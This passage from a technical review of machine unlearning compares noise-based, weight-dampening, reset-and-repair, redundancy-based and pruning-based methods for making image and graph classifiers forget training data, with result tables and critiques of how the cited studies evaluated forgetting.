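Here $p$ is the number of weights, $N_r$ is the size of the retain set, $\omega$ is the share of the data to be forgotten, and $\Delta$ is the distance between the best weights for the forget set and those for the retain set. The first term is the error that full retraining would also have. The second is the extra error from unlearning, which rises with the amount of data to forget and with how much that data differs from the retained data.

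Suppose an operator wants a model with 100 weights to forget 10,000 of 100,000 examples, $\Delta$ is 1 and the sample contains 1,000 retained examples. Ignoring constants, the error is about 0.033 for retraining, 0.065 for unlearning, 0.13 for leaving the original model unchanged and 0.32 for training a new model on the sample alone. Xie and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. When at least half the data remains and $\omega\Delta$ is at most 1, no method with the same information can improve on their method's worst-case error by more than a constant factor. A variant of their method also reaches the best possible rate for larger values of $\omega\Delta$.

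The guarantee concerns accuracy, not privacy. Xie and colleagues aim to correct the bias that unwanted data introduces, and they do not require the result to be indistinguishable from a retrained model. The guarantee also requires many more examples than weights in both the forget set and the sample, so a forget set of 100 photographs is far too small for a network with 11 million weights.

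## Experiments with noise shaped by Fisher information

Fisher forgetting, which Golatkar and colleagues adapted from the theory for deep networks in 2019, adds noise but omits the Newton step. An operator runs the retained images through the trained network, computes one score per weight, and adds noise to each weight according to its score. The network is not trained further. The forget set affects the noise only because its images are left out of the average used to compute the scores.

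### The original tests

Golatkar and colleagues used a shortened version of All-CNN, a small convolutional network. They pretrained it on 100 other categories, then trained it on CIFAR-10 or photographs of ten celebrities. The forget set was either 100 images of one class or the whole class. Every test used the same noise setting, $\lambda=5\times10^{-7}$, and the table gives averages over three random seeds. Before unlearning, the network made no errors on its training data, and its test error was 14.4% on CIFAR-10 and 10.2% on the faces.

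| Removed | Model | Retain error | Forget error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 CIFAR-10 images | Retrained | 0% | 19.3% | 14.6% |
| | Fisher forgetting | 8.0% | 23.3% | 19.8% |
| | Variational forgetting | 8.8% | 6.3% | 20.9% |
| One CIFAR-10 class | Retrained | 0% | 100% | 21.1% |
| | Fisher forgetting | 2.6% | 100% | 23.7% |
| | Variational forgetting | 2.3% | 100% | 22.8% |
| 100 photographs of one person | Retrained | 0% | 15.3% | 10.3% |
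| | Fisher forgetting | 4.8% | 8.0% | 14.5% |
| | Variational forgetting | 4.8% | 8.0% | 13.7% |
| All photographs of one person | Retrained | 0% | 100% | 18.4% |
| | Fisher forgetting | 3.3% | 100% | 21.0% |
| | Variational forgetting | 2.8% | 100% | 20.9% |

Using the noise to remove 100 CIFAR-10 images, 0.2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy by more than five points, while retraining without them lowered it by almost nothing. Error on the retained data also varied widely between seeds, averaging 8.0% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The same noise setting produced about half as much forgetting as it should have on the 100 photographs and slightly too much on the 100 CIFAR-10 images.

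Removing a whole class did less harm to performance on the retain set. Test error is harder to interpret here because the test images still include the removed class, which makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10. If both models get all of those images wrong, error on the other nine classes is about 12% for the retrained model and 15% for Fisher forgetting.

The damage may be smaller partly because the network no longer needs some of the weights it used for the removed class. Golatkar and colleagues illustrated this with two networks trained on handwritten digits from the same random seed, one with the fives and one without. Some filters (small pattern detectors) had specialised in fives and differed between the networks, while others were identical. The noise destroyed the specialised filters. When only 100 images of a class are removed, the network still needs such filters to recognise the rest of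 the class.

Variational forgetting searches for the largest noise that keeps the loss on the retained data low. Golatkar and colleagues expected it to be more robust than Fisher forgetting where the loss surface is irregular. Its accuracy was mostly similar to Fisher forgetting's, but with 100 CIFAR-10 images removed, it made more errors on the retained images than on the forgotten ones.

The researchers repeated the tests on a reduced ResNet-18 with half the filters and without the final residual block. Retain error after Fisher forgetting was 7.6% when the model forgot 100 CIFAR-10 images and 3.8% when it forgot a class, similar to the earlier results.

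By accuracy alone, a simpler method was better than noise at forgetting a class. Training the network to increase its loss on the removed CIFAR-10 class, while still training it on the rest, gave 100% forget error, no retain error and 20.2% test error. The case for noise therefore depended on other measurements. When Golatkar and colleagues trained each model on the full data again, the simpler methods quickly regained perfect performance on the forgotten images. The noise methods took longer, closer to the time the retrained model needed. However, noise that damages the whole network can also delay relearning, so not all of the extra time is evidence of forgetting.

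The original network was as confident about the forgotten images as about the rest of its training data. Either noise method brought its confidence on them closer to the retrained model's, without the cluster of near-chance predictions that random labels had produced.

### Two later tests that disagree

Two groups tested Fisher forgetting on ResNet-18 as a baseline for their own methods and got very different results. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, found that it ruined the network. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, found that the network kept most or nearly all of its accuracy. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small images, and CIFAR-20 groups the same images into 20 broader classes.

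| Study and data | Removed | Retain accuracy: retrained | Retain accuracy: Fisher | Forget accuracy: retrained | Forget accuracy: Fisher | Time relative to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | one class | 72.83% | 1.18% | 0% | 0% | 16× |
| Foster and colleagues, CIFAR-20 | one class | 82.11% | 5.76% | 0% | 0% | 13× |
| Foster and colleagues, CIFAR-20 | part of a class (rockets) | 81.54% | 5.20% | 10.74% | 0.78% | 14× |
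| Foster and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100 random images | 91.45% | 12.74% | 94.10% | 11.85% | 10× |
| Jia and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | one class | 100% | 99.45% | 0% | 20.07% | 0.9× |
| Jia and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | random 10% | 100% | 92.05% | 94.59% | 92.16% | 0.9× |

Random guessing would be right about 1% of the time on CIFAR-100, 5% on CIFAR-20 and 10% on CIFAR-10, so the networks in the first four rows did little better than guessing. Foster and colleagues note that Tarun and colleagues also found heavy losses on the retain set in an earlier benchmark.

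Jia and colleagues compared Fisher forgetting with three other approximate methods: further training on the retain set, gradient ascent on the forget set, and a Newton-type correction. Fisher forgetting had the smallest average gap to the retrained model for class forgetting, at 5.3 points, but the largest for random forgetting, at 5.1 points. After random forgetting with the Fisher method, the model's test accuracy was 88.1%, compared with 94.4% for the retrained model.

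The random-forgetting results also suggest that the noise was not selective. In the test by Jia and colleagues, the unlearned network misclassified 7.84% of the forgotten images and 7.95% of the retained ones, while the retrained model misclassified 5.41% of the forgotten images and none of the retained ones. Fisher forgetting came near the retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten images by making the network worse on all its training data. Foster and colleagues' collapsed CIFAR-10 network also had nearly equal accuracy on forgotten and retained images.

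This result is expected, because leaving out a random sample barely changes the average over the retain set, so the scores, and therefore the noise, are almost the same whichever images are to be forgotten. In the original CIFAR-10 test, error did rise more on the 100 forgotten images than on the retain set as a whole, but those images all came from one class. Golatkar and colleagues report a single error for the entire retain set, so we cannot tell whether error rose just as much on the remaining images of that class.

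### Possible explanations for the disagreement

The two studies are most comparable in their tests of random forgetting on CIFAR-10, where both used ResNet-18. The model collapsed when Foster and colleagues removed only 100 images but not when Jia and colleagues removed 10% of the training set, so the size of the forget set cannot explain the difference.

The noise was probably too strong, although this is an inference. Jia and colleagues say that Fisher forgetting needs careful tuning for each combination of data and network, and they searched for a setting between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-6}$. If the noise follows the fourth-root formula, its standard deviation varies by a factor of 5.6 across that range, and the expected rise in retain loss varies by a factor of 32. Foster and colleagues describe a 50-run search for their own method's settings, but they give no noise setting for Fisher forgetting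 and mention no search for one. They also describe the noise as depending on a weight's importance to the forget set relative to the retain set, whereas the original formula uses only the retain set. Their code may still have followed the original formula.

Jia and colleagues point out that the original code for Fisher forgetting removes the output for a forgotten class, while the other methods leave the network's structure intact. A network without that output cannot predict the class, so the 100% forget error in the original class tests doesn't show whether the noise made the network forget. Jia and colleagues measured a forget accuracy of 20.07%, which suggests that their version kept the output. Removing the output cannot have caused the collapse that Foster and colleagues found, because the network also collapsed when they made it forget 100 random images, which did not involve removing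 a class.

Network size may explain why a noise setting from 2019 would fail on a full ResNet-18, though it does not explain the difference between the two later studies. At a fixed noise setting, the expected damage grows with the number of weights. Golatkar and colleagues halved the filters, which leaves most convolutional layers with a quarter of their weights. None of these studies varied network size alone, so this too is an inference. The 99.45% result at least shows that a full ResNet-18 can remain usable after the procedure.

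On CIFAR-10, Fisher forgetting took 54 minutes in the study by Foster and colleagues and 38 in the one by Jia and colleagues. Retraining took about 5 minutes for Foster and colleagues, who stopped training early, and 42 for Jia and colleagues. The reported ratios of forgetting time to retraining time, 10 and 0.9, therefore differ mostly because the retraining times differ.

The running time of Fisher forgetting also grew almost in proportion to the number of classes, at about 300 seconds per class in all four tests by Foster and colleagues. The exact diagonal Fisher requires a separate gradient for every label of every image, which would explain this growth. Jia and colleagues add that the calculation makes poor use of a graphics processor's parallelism. Drawing one label per image from the model's predictions, as Kunstner and colleagues suggest, would remove the dependence on the number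 of classes.

### Linear models, where the theory nearly holds

The 2021 comparison by Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested the noise in logistic regression, where the Newton step works and leaves only a small error for the noise to hide. They made the deletions hard by removing unusual examples from a single class until the retrained model lost 10% of its test accuracy. They measured the difference between two accuracies by dividing it by their sum. At a moderate noise level, $\sigma=1$, the Fisher method's test accuracy differed from the best achievable by 0.16% to 1.7% across the six data sets, and its accuracy on the deleted data differed from the retrained model's by 0.02% to 15%. On this measure, accuracies of 37% and 50% differ by 15%.

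Mahadevan and Mathioudakis also tested DeltaGrad, which reconstructs the training steps without the deleted data and then adds equally strong noise to every weight. At $\sigma=100$ on the ten handwritten digits, the test accuracy score was about 79% for DeltaGrad and 40% for the Fisher method. This favours noise shaped by the Fisher matrix. But the two methods scale their noise differently, and when the researchers measured the effect of noise without any deletions, the Fisher noise moved the weights less at the same setting.

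The full matrix limited the method to small models. With 28 or 54 input features, the Fisher method without noise ran roughly 50 to 200 times as fast as retraining. With 2,000 or 3,072 features and $\sigma=1$, the method was at best 1.3 times as fast as retraining on one data set and slower on the other.

### Noise on selected weights

By 2026, researchers were also using Fisher information to choose which weights receive noise. One method computes Fisher scores on the forget set to find the most influential weights in each layer, and adds noise only to those. It learns the noise by maximising the loss on the forgotten images. Unlike Fisher forgetting, it needs no retained data.

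In this method the noise causes the forgetting, whereas in Fisher forgetting it hides the distance between the original and retrained weights. Leaving most weights untouched should limit the damage that accumulates across a large network. However, a weight that matters to the forget set can matter just as much to the retain set, and the method cannot check this without retained data. Maximising the forget loss can also overshoot in random forgetting.

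### What comparison with a retrained model can show

The CIFAR-100 test by Foster and colleagues shows why forgetting and retained performance have to be read together. Fisher forgetting left the network unable to classify anything, yet the network nearly matched the retrained model on two measures of forgetting. Forget accuracy was 0% for both models, and the score under a membership inference attack was 0.0% after Fisher forgetting, against 1.0% for the retrained model.

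The number of retrained models also limits the precision of the comparison. With 100 CIFAR-10 images removed, the retrained model's forget error had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across three seeds, so the difference between its 19.3% and Fisher forgetting's 23.3% could easily be chance. On the 100 photographs, the retrained model's error varied by 0.6 points and Fisher forgetting's by 2.7, so the difference between the retrained model's 15.3% and Fisher forgetting's 8.0% is better evidence that the method forgot too little.

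Comparing test accuracy with a retrained model's is uninformative for some forget sets. When Mahadevan and Mathioudakis deleted data evenly across classes, the test accuracy of a retrained linear model hardly changed until more than 90% of the data was gone. An unlearning method that does nothing would match the retrained model's test accuracy on smaller deletions of this kind, so they used deletions concentrated in one class.

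Finally, reaching the right forget accuracy does not show that the information is gone, because models with similar accuracy can have very different weights. For Fisher forgetting on CIFAR-10, Golatkar and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the remaining information of about 33,000 nats after removing 100 images and 458,000 nats after removing a class, even though class removal gave exactly the right forget accuracy and a lower retain error. Variational forgetting lowered the bound for class removal only to 372,000 nats.

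## Experiments that shrink or reset weights important to the forgotten data

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks a small share of a network's weights and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas Fisher forgetting adds noise to every weight. Foster and colleagues, who introduced SSD, assume that a large network stores details of particular examples in weights that matter little to the rest of the data. Shrinking those weights should remove details such as who is in a photograph but spare general abilities such as detecting that it shows a person.

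### How SSD works

SSD has four steps and involves no further training:

1. After the original training, the operator computes the diagonal Fisher on all the training data and stores it. SSD does not need the training data again.
2. When a request arrives, the operator computes the diagonal Fisher on the forget set.
3. For each weight, the operator divides the forget set's score by the stored score. If this ratio, $r_i$, is no higher than a threshold $\alpha$, the weight keeps its value.
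4. If the ratio is higher than $\alpha$, the operator multiplies the weight by

$$\beta_i=\min\left(\frac{\lambda}{r_i},\,1\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much of a selected weight remains, and the limit of 1 prevents any weight from growing.

Foster and colleagues developed this rule from two cruder ones. Removing every weight with a non-zero score on the forget set would destroy the network, since nearly every weight has one. Removing only the weights whose ratio exceeds $\alpha$ would spare most of the network, but it would treat a weight just over the threshold the same as one with a ratio a hundred times higher. They therefore shrink the selected weights in proportion to the ratio instead of removing them.

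The table below shows what happens to three weights with ratios of 5, 12 and 25 under their usual settings, $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$. The last column applies the quadratic formula, under which shrinking a weight raises the retain loss $(1-\beta)^2$ times as much as removing it.

| Ratio | Share of the weight that remains | Retain loss, relative to removal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0% |
| 12 | 8.3% | 84% |
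| 25 | 4% | 92% |

At the threshold, the factor drops abruptly from 1 to $\lambda/\alpha$, which is 10% here. A weight with a ratio of 9.9 stays intact, while one with a ratio of 10.1 loses nine tenths of its value, causing 81% of the damage of full removal. Setting $\lambda$ equal to $\alpha$ would remove this jump. With both at 10, the weights with ratios of 12 and 25 would keep 83% and 40% of their values.

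Foster and colleagues used $\alpha=50$ and $\lambda=0.1$ for photographs of faces because the classes are much more alike. With these settings, every selected weight keeps less than 0.2% of its value, so the method effectively prunes it.

### The threshold depends on the size of the forget set

SSD compares the forget set with all the training data, including the forget set itself. Foster and colleagues chose this over comparing it with the retain set because the retain set changes with every request, while the scores for the full data need computing only once. When the forget set is small, the two comparisons are nearly identical.

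SSD changes a weight when its importance to the forget set exceeds $\alpha$ times its importance to the full training data. Because the full data includes the forget set, a larger forget set makes this test harder to pass. If the forget set makes up a share $\omega$ of the training data and the scores average the squared gradients of individual images, the ratio of the two scores cannot exceed $1/\omega$. One class of CIFAR-100 is 1% of the data, so ratios can reach 100, and a threshold of 10 is equivalent to a threshold of 11 against the retain set alone. One class of CIFAR-20 is 5%, so ratios can reach only 20, and the same threshold is equivalent to 19. One class of CIFAR-10 is 10%, so no ratio can exceed 10, and SSD with $\alpha=10$ would change nothing. An operator therefore has to lower $\alpha$ for large requests, which Foster and colleagues leave to future work.

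### The original results

Foster and colleagues tested SSD on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with 85 million weights. The forget set was a whole class, part of a class (such as the sea images within a broader CIFAR-20 class) or 100 random images.

| Forget set and network | Retain accuracy: original | SSD | Retrained | Forget accuracy: original | SSD | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
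| Rockets, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.3% | 74.5% | 72.8% | 80.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Rockets, CIFAR-100, transformer | 88.9% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 94.7% | 0% | 0% |
| A class of vehicles, CIFAR-20, transformer | 95.7% | 93.1% | 94.9% | 95.2% | 0% | 0% |
| One person's face, ResNet-18 | 98.5% | 98.4% | 100% | 97.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Sea, part of a CIFAR-20 class, ResNet-18 | 82.4% | 81.7% | 81.3% | 96.3% | 75.4% | 91.5% |
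| Sea, part of a CIFAR-20 class, transformer | 95.7% | 95.6% | 94.6% | 99.2% | 97.1% | 95.1% |
| 100 random images, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.7% | 88.7% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 93.6% | 94.1% |

To forget the rockets, SSD changed 1.7% of ResNet-18's weights. Accuracy on the retained data fell by almost two points but stayed above the retrained model's. A membership inference attack flagged 93.4% of the rocket images as training data before unlearning and 2.2% afterwards, close to the retrained model's 1.0%. SSD took about two minutes, compared with 30 for retraining. In a similar test, computing the stored scores took 84% of SSD's running time. SSD has no random step, so repeating it on the same network gives the same result, but results vary between separately trained networks.

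SSD erred in both directions on the sea images. The retrained model still recognised most of them because it had learned from the other images in the broader class. On ResNet-18, SSD forgot too much, leaving accuracy on the sea images 16 points below the retrained model's. On the transformer, with a threshold of 25, it forgot too little. The attack still flagged 82% of the sea images, compared with 66% for the retrained model and 88% for the original. Retain accuracy fell by less than a point in both cases, so it did not reveal either error.

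### Why random samples are harder

Removing 100 random images lowered ResNet-18's retain accuracy by two points on average, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. The original network and the settings were the same each time, so the spread must come from the choice of images. Forget accuracy ended close to the retrained model's, but it was only 1.2 points above the retrained model's before unlearning. Leaving the network unchanged would have given nearly the right forget accuracy and better retain accuracy.

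Some weights specialise in features particular to one class. A random sample contains the same mixture of classes as the rest of the data, so most weights have a ratio near 1. Foster and colleagues recognise this overlap as an open problem for random forgetting.

Unusual images can still raise a weight's ratio above the threshold. Suppose that one of the 100 images has a squared gradient 1,000 times the average for some weight, while the other 99 are average. The ratio is then about 11, so SSD shrinks the weight. In a random sample of 5,000, the same image would raise the ratio only to 1.2, and SSD would leave the weight alone. The damage from forgetting a small sample therefore depends on which unusual images it contains, while SSD may shrink almost nothing when the sample is large.

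### Repeated requests and badly chosen settings

SSD has no repair step, so Foster and colleagues warn that it can process only a finite number of requests before retain accuracy starts to fall, and fewer if its settings cause large changes. The stored scores also go out of date as weights shrink. Foster and colleagues expect this to do little harm, because the only consequence they foresee is that SSD would protect some weights it has already shrunk. They do not consider that after one weight shrinks, the predictions may depend more on another, whose stored score would then be too low to protect it. Foster and colleagues did not test SSD on a series of requests.

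They chose $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ with an automatic search of 50 trials on only two classes, then used those values for all the ResNet-18 tests on CIFAR images. The settings do not suit every class. In *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024) applied SSD to five CIFAR-100 classes with the same $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. On four of them, ResNet-18 lost less than three points of retain accuracy. On the fifth, images of babies, its retain accuracy was 44.1%, compared with 73.1% for the retrained model. With the transformer, SSD forgot too little of the lamp class, leaving a forget accuracy of 36.9% instead of zero.

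### DeepClean: reset the weights, then repair the network

Further training can undo some of the damage. *DeepClean* (Shi, Ghalyan and colleagues, 2023) divides each weight's Fisher score on the forget set by its score on the retain set, and sets the weight to zero if the ratio exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. It then freezes the other weights and trains the zeroed ones on the retain set for up to three passes. This requires the retain set, which SSD can run without.

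Shi and colleagues use far lower thresholds than SSD: 2 for forgetting a class and usually 1.1 for forgetting a random 10% of the data. In one of their networks, a threshold of 1 would select about half the weights. They measured retain accuracy before and after the repair on VGG-16, an older image network.

| Forget set | Retain accuracy: weights zeroed | After repair | Retrained | Forget accuracy: after repair | Retrained |
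|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random 10% | 16.5% | 95.6% | 92.8% | 88.7% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, one class | 12.8% | 90.9% | 91.8% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, random 10% | 1.4% | 88.7% | 100% | 66.4% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100, one class | 99.9% | 96.8% | 84.3% | 0% | 0% |

In three of the four tests, zeroing the weights reduced the network to little better than guessing. Training had adjusted the weights jointly, so removing many at once did much more harm than expected from their individual scores. In the fourth test, the network kept almost all its accuracy without repair, and the repair lowered it. The repair also complicates the comparison with retraining. After forgetting the random CIFAR-10 images, DeepClean's network had higher retain accuracy than the retrained model, but it had also trained on the retained images for longer.

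Low thresholds did not guarantee forgetting. When ResNet-18 had to forget a random 10% of CIFAR-100, DeepClean's forget accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 61.0% for the retrained model, and its membership attack score was 54%, compared with 14%. Retain accuracy was 99.9%, so the network had fully recovered its performance on the retained data without forgetting enough. The frozen weights are a plausible reason, since they still hold any information from the forget set and the new weights are trained to work with them.

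On CIFAR-10 the error was partly deliberate. A threshold near 2 brought the attack score close to the retrained model's, but Shi and colleagues preferred 1.1 because it pushed forget accuracy below the retrained model's. They suspected that similar images in the retain set had made the retrained model too accurate on the forget set. An operator who accepts the retrained model as the standard would treat the four-point gap in forget accuracy as excessive forgetting.

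### Loss-free SSD: scores without labels

SSD computes its scores from the loss, which requires the correct label of every image. An operator may not have the labels, for example when removing a catalogue of copyrighted pictures that may or may not have been in the training data. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* replaces the Fisher score with the sensitivity of the network's output $f(x)$:

$$\Omega_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\,\lVert f(x_n)\rVert^2}{\partial w_i}\right|$$

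The rest of SSD stays the same. This score averages the size of each gradient, while the Fisher score averages its square. If a weight's gradients are ten times as large on the forget set as on the training data, its ratio is about 100 with the Fisher score but 10 with this one, so thresholds do not carry over directly. The new score can also miss weights that affect the output, because it is zero for a weight that shifts the output from one class to another without changing its overall size.

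Foster and colleagues varied the threshold for the loss-free version on the CIFAR-100 rockets, with $\lambda=1$. The original ResNet-18 was 76.3% accurate on the retain data and 80.9% accurate on the forget data.

| Threshold $\alpha$ | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 74.7% | 0% |
| 10 | 75.7% | 0% |
| 25 | 76.1% | 0% |
| 50 | 76.3% | 71.9% |

Any threshold from 5 to 25 worked, while a lower one badly damaged the network and a higher one left it still able to recognise most of the class. An operator forgetting a whole class can find this range without retraining, because the target forget accuracy is zero, but the target is unknown when only part of a class is to be forgotten. With a threshold of 10, the loss-free version reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on the sea images to 18.1%, much further below the retrained model's 91.5% than SSD had. Its retain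 accuracy of 79.8% was also lower than SSD's.

### Different settings for different layers

SSD uses one threshold for the whole network, but layers differ. Early layers tend to detect general features such as edges, and later ones features of particular classes. Cho, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *FiCABU*, a design for a low-power chip that unlearns on the device itself, found that most of the weights selected by SSD were in the later layers. They made two changes:

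- **Early stopping.** The chip shrinks weights one layer at a time, starting at the output. It measures forget accuracy at set points and stops when this has fallen to the level of random guessing, so the earlier layers may never change.
- **Settings that vary with depth.** Both $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ rise from their usual values at the output to ten times those values at the input. A weight in the first layer then needs a ratio above 100 before the chip shrinks it. The jump at the threshold remains, because $\lambda/\alpha$ is still 10%.

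Cho and colleagues tested both changes on parts of CIFAR-20 classes. Averaged over the forget sets other than rockets and mushrooms, ResNet-18's retain accuracy fell from 97.0% before unlearning to 92.3% after SSD. It was 93.1% with early stopping and 92.6% with depth-dependent settings. The benefit was larger on the chip, which stores each weight in only eight bits. Retain accuracy there was 88.9% with SSD alone and 93.1% with both changes combined. Early stopping also cut the computation for these forget sets by 88%.

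Random-guessing accuracy is the wrong target for these forget sets. Guessing gives 5% accuracy on CIFAR-20, but the retrained ResNet-18 of Foster and colleagues correctly classified 10.7% of the rocket images and 91.5% of the sea images. Cho and colleagues included only forget sets on which SSD reduced accuracy to the guessing level, and they trained no model without the forgotten images for comparison. Their figures are therefore better evidence about retained accuracy than about forgetting.

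On faces, early stopping needed about a hundred-thousandth of SSD's computation, which suggests that it changed little outside the final layer. The face network's early layers may therefore still contain usable information about the removed person, like those of Golatkar and colleagues' shallow baseline, which failed the relearning test.

Uneven layers cause a different problem in graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as products that customers buy together, using each item's own features and those of its neighbours. When the features come from text and pictures, the input layer can contain most of the network's weights, and applying the same rule to every layer changes too many of them. In *Stable Multimodal Graph Unlearning via Feature-Dimension Aware Quantile Selection*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore select the weights with the highest ratios in each layer,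 taking a fixed share of the layer's weights, and use a smaller share for a wide input layer. The best share in their tests was 20% or 30%, depending on the data.

Their rule also removes SSD's jump at the cut-off. It multiplies a selected weight by the layer's cut-off ratio divided by the weight's own ratio, so a weight exactly at the cut-off does not change. If the cut-off is 4, weights with ratios of 5, 12 and 25 keep 80%, 33% and 16% of their values. However, the rule always selects the same share of weights, even if no weights are specialised for the forget set.

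Zhou and colleagues removed 10% of the items from networks of fashion products and books, then compared this rule with a fixed threshold of 10, like SSD's. The new rule's F1 score on test items (a measure of accuracy that balances false positives and missed cases) was about 3 to 5 points higher on the products and 9 to 13 points higher on the books. Treating the input layer like the others lowered the score by 2 to 10 points. Zhou and colleagues did not measure forgetting in this comparison, so some of the advantage could come from forgetting less. In a separate test of the full method, a membership attack did little better than chance.

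### Weights the forgotten data needs, or weights the retained data can spare

All these methods look for weights with a special importance to the forget set. The opposite approach is to ignore the forget set and reset weights that the retained data hardly uses. Three weights with invented scores show the difference:

| Weight | Score on retain set | Score on forget set | Important to the forget set | High ratio | Redundant for the retain set |
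|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | yes | no | no |
| B | 0.01 | 0.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | no | no | yes |

Resetting weight A would harm performance on the retained data. Resetting weight C would do little harm but would remove almost none of the forgotten data's influence. Selecting by the ratio resets only weight B, while selecting by redundancy resets both B and C, and therefore many more weights overall.

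In federated learning, several participants train a shared model without exchanging their data, and one of them may later ask to withdraw. In *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that much of what the model learned from that participant's data is redundant, because it could have learned the same things from the others' data. A model retrained without the withdrawn data would still learn them. Wei and colleagues therefore want to remove only what the model memorised from the withdrawn data alone, and they expect to find it mostly in weights that matter little to the remaining participants.

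FedMemPrune averages the remaining participants' gradients and selects the weights with the smallest average gradients. It resets those weights to random starting values, then trains the whole network on the remaining data. No step uses the withdrawn data. As in the batch shortcut for the Fisher score, gradients of opposite sign can cancel, so a weight that matters for two participants' data can look redundant.

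To measure forgetting, Wei and colleagues gave each withdrawn image a memorisation score, which is the original model's probability of classifying it correctly minus the average probability for three retrained models. They measured accuracy separately for images with high and low scores. The table shows the results for CIFAR-100 with images spread evenly over ten participants, one of whom withdrew. FedOSD raises the loss on the withdrawn data while limiting conflict with the other participants' gradients.

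| Withdrawn images | Retrained | FedMemPrune | FedOSD | A Fisher-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most memorised 5% | 23.2% | 30.8% | 54.0% | 47.5% |
| Next 5% | 27.1% | 28.7% | 47.9% | 43.6% |
| Least memorised 80% | 91.1% | 89.5% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| All withdrawn images | 81.4% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 82.0% |
| Test images | 62.3% | 63.3% | 58.6% | 57.2% |

FedOSD came closest to the retrained model's accuracy on the withdrawn images as a whole, but only because two errors cancelled out. It classified too many of the most memorised images correctly, and too few of those it should have been able to classify from the other participants' data. FedMemPrune was close to the retrained model in every group, though less closely on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy in the second group was 50.4% against the retrained model's 34.4%.

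The retrained models have low accuracy on the most memorised images partly because an image gets a high memorisation score when those models misclassify it. If the same three models were also used for the 23.2% baseline, a newly retrained model would probably be more accurate than that, and FedMemPrune's 30.8% might be closer to the new model's accuracy than it is to the baseline.

These results do not isolate the effect of the selection rule, because the methods also differ in how they change the weights and how long they train afterwards. Wei and colleagues compared rules within their own method and report that selecting weights by redundancy gave a better balance between forgetting and test accuracy than two rules selecting them by importance to the forgotten data. Neither of those two rules uses a ratio like SSD's, which already avoids weights such as A.

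Redundancy also requires changing far more of the weights. FedMemPrune reset 30% to 40% of them on CIFAR-10 and 80% to 85% on CIFAR-100, then trained for 30 and 40 rounds respectively. Training alone left the most memorised images largely intact, so the reset contributed to the forgetting. But Wei and colleagues found that resetting 60% or more could make the method behave like retraining and take nearly as long. They consider unlearning closer to partial retraining than to a small correction, because even slight changes to the original weights raised the loss sharply in their networks. Golatkar and colleagues had found that the loss stayed almost flat along the path between models, but those models shared a pretrained starting point.

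## Experiments that prune a network before or during unlearning

Pruning sets weights to zero and keeps them there, whereas DeepClean and FedMemPrune retrain the weights they reset. Jia and colleagues combined pruning with unlearning in a procedure they call "prune first, then unlearn". They prune only to reduce the number of weights that can differ from the retrained model's, and rely on the unlearning step to forget.

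Jia and colleagues usually use one-shot magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights in a single step until the network reaches a chosen sparsity. At 95% sparsity, ResNet-18 keeps about 550,000 of its 11 million weights. After pruning, they apply one of the four methods they compared on dense networks: fine-tuning (further training on the retain set), gradient ascent, Fisher forgetting or influence unlearning (the Newton-type correction).

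### The error bound for sparse models

The theoretical argument concerns gradient ascent. To remove one example, gradient ascent adds back the gradients that the example contributed during training. This undoes the example's direct effect. But the example also shifted the weights at which training computed every later gradient, and this indirect effect remains. Jia and colleagues show that its size, the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights, is at most about

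$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}(t-1)\,\lVert m\odot(w_t-w_0)\rVert\,\sigma(m)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is the number of training steps. The learning rate is squared because the indirect effect takes two steps, one that shifts the weights and a later one whose gradient changes as a result. More training steps allow more of these indirect effects. The mask $m$ is 1 for each remaining weight and 0 for each pruned one, so the next factor is the distance the remaining weights moved during training. The last factor, $\sigma(m)$, is the largest curvature of the loss among the remaining weights, which determines how much a shift in the weights changes later gradients.

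Pruning can reduce the last two factors. If all weights had moved equally far, removing 95% of them would cut the distance to 22% of its original value, the square root of 0.05. Magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights, which probably moved further than average, so the real reduction is likely to be smaller.

The bound proves much less than the experiments were meant to show. It covers the removal of a single example, and its derivation drops terms with higher powers of the learning rate. The derivation also uses gradients computed at the starting weights, whereas the experiments ran gradient ascent from the trained weights for five passes over the forget set. Because the bound is an upper bound, it can fall while the actual error stays the same, and it would be zero for a network with no weights left. The retrained model in the proof has the same mask as the unlearned one, so the bound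 does not limit the distance to a dense retrained model or account for anything the mask reveals about the deleted example.

### Results at 95% sparsity

Jia and colleagues compared dense and sparse versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results for forgetting one class, with test accuracy measured only on the other nine.

| Method | Forget error: dense | Sparse | Retain accuracy: dense | Sparse | Test accuracy: dense | Sparse |
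|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.99% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 22.5% | 73.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 93.1% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 87.7% | 86.6% | 82.6% |
| Fisher forgetting | 79.9% | 94.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 94.2% | 94.0% |
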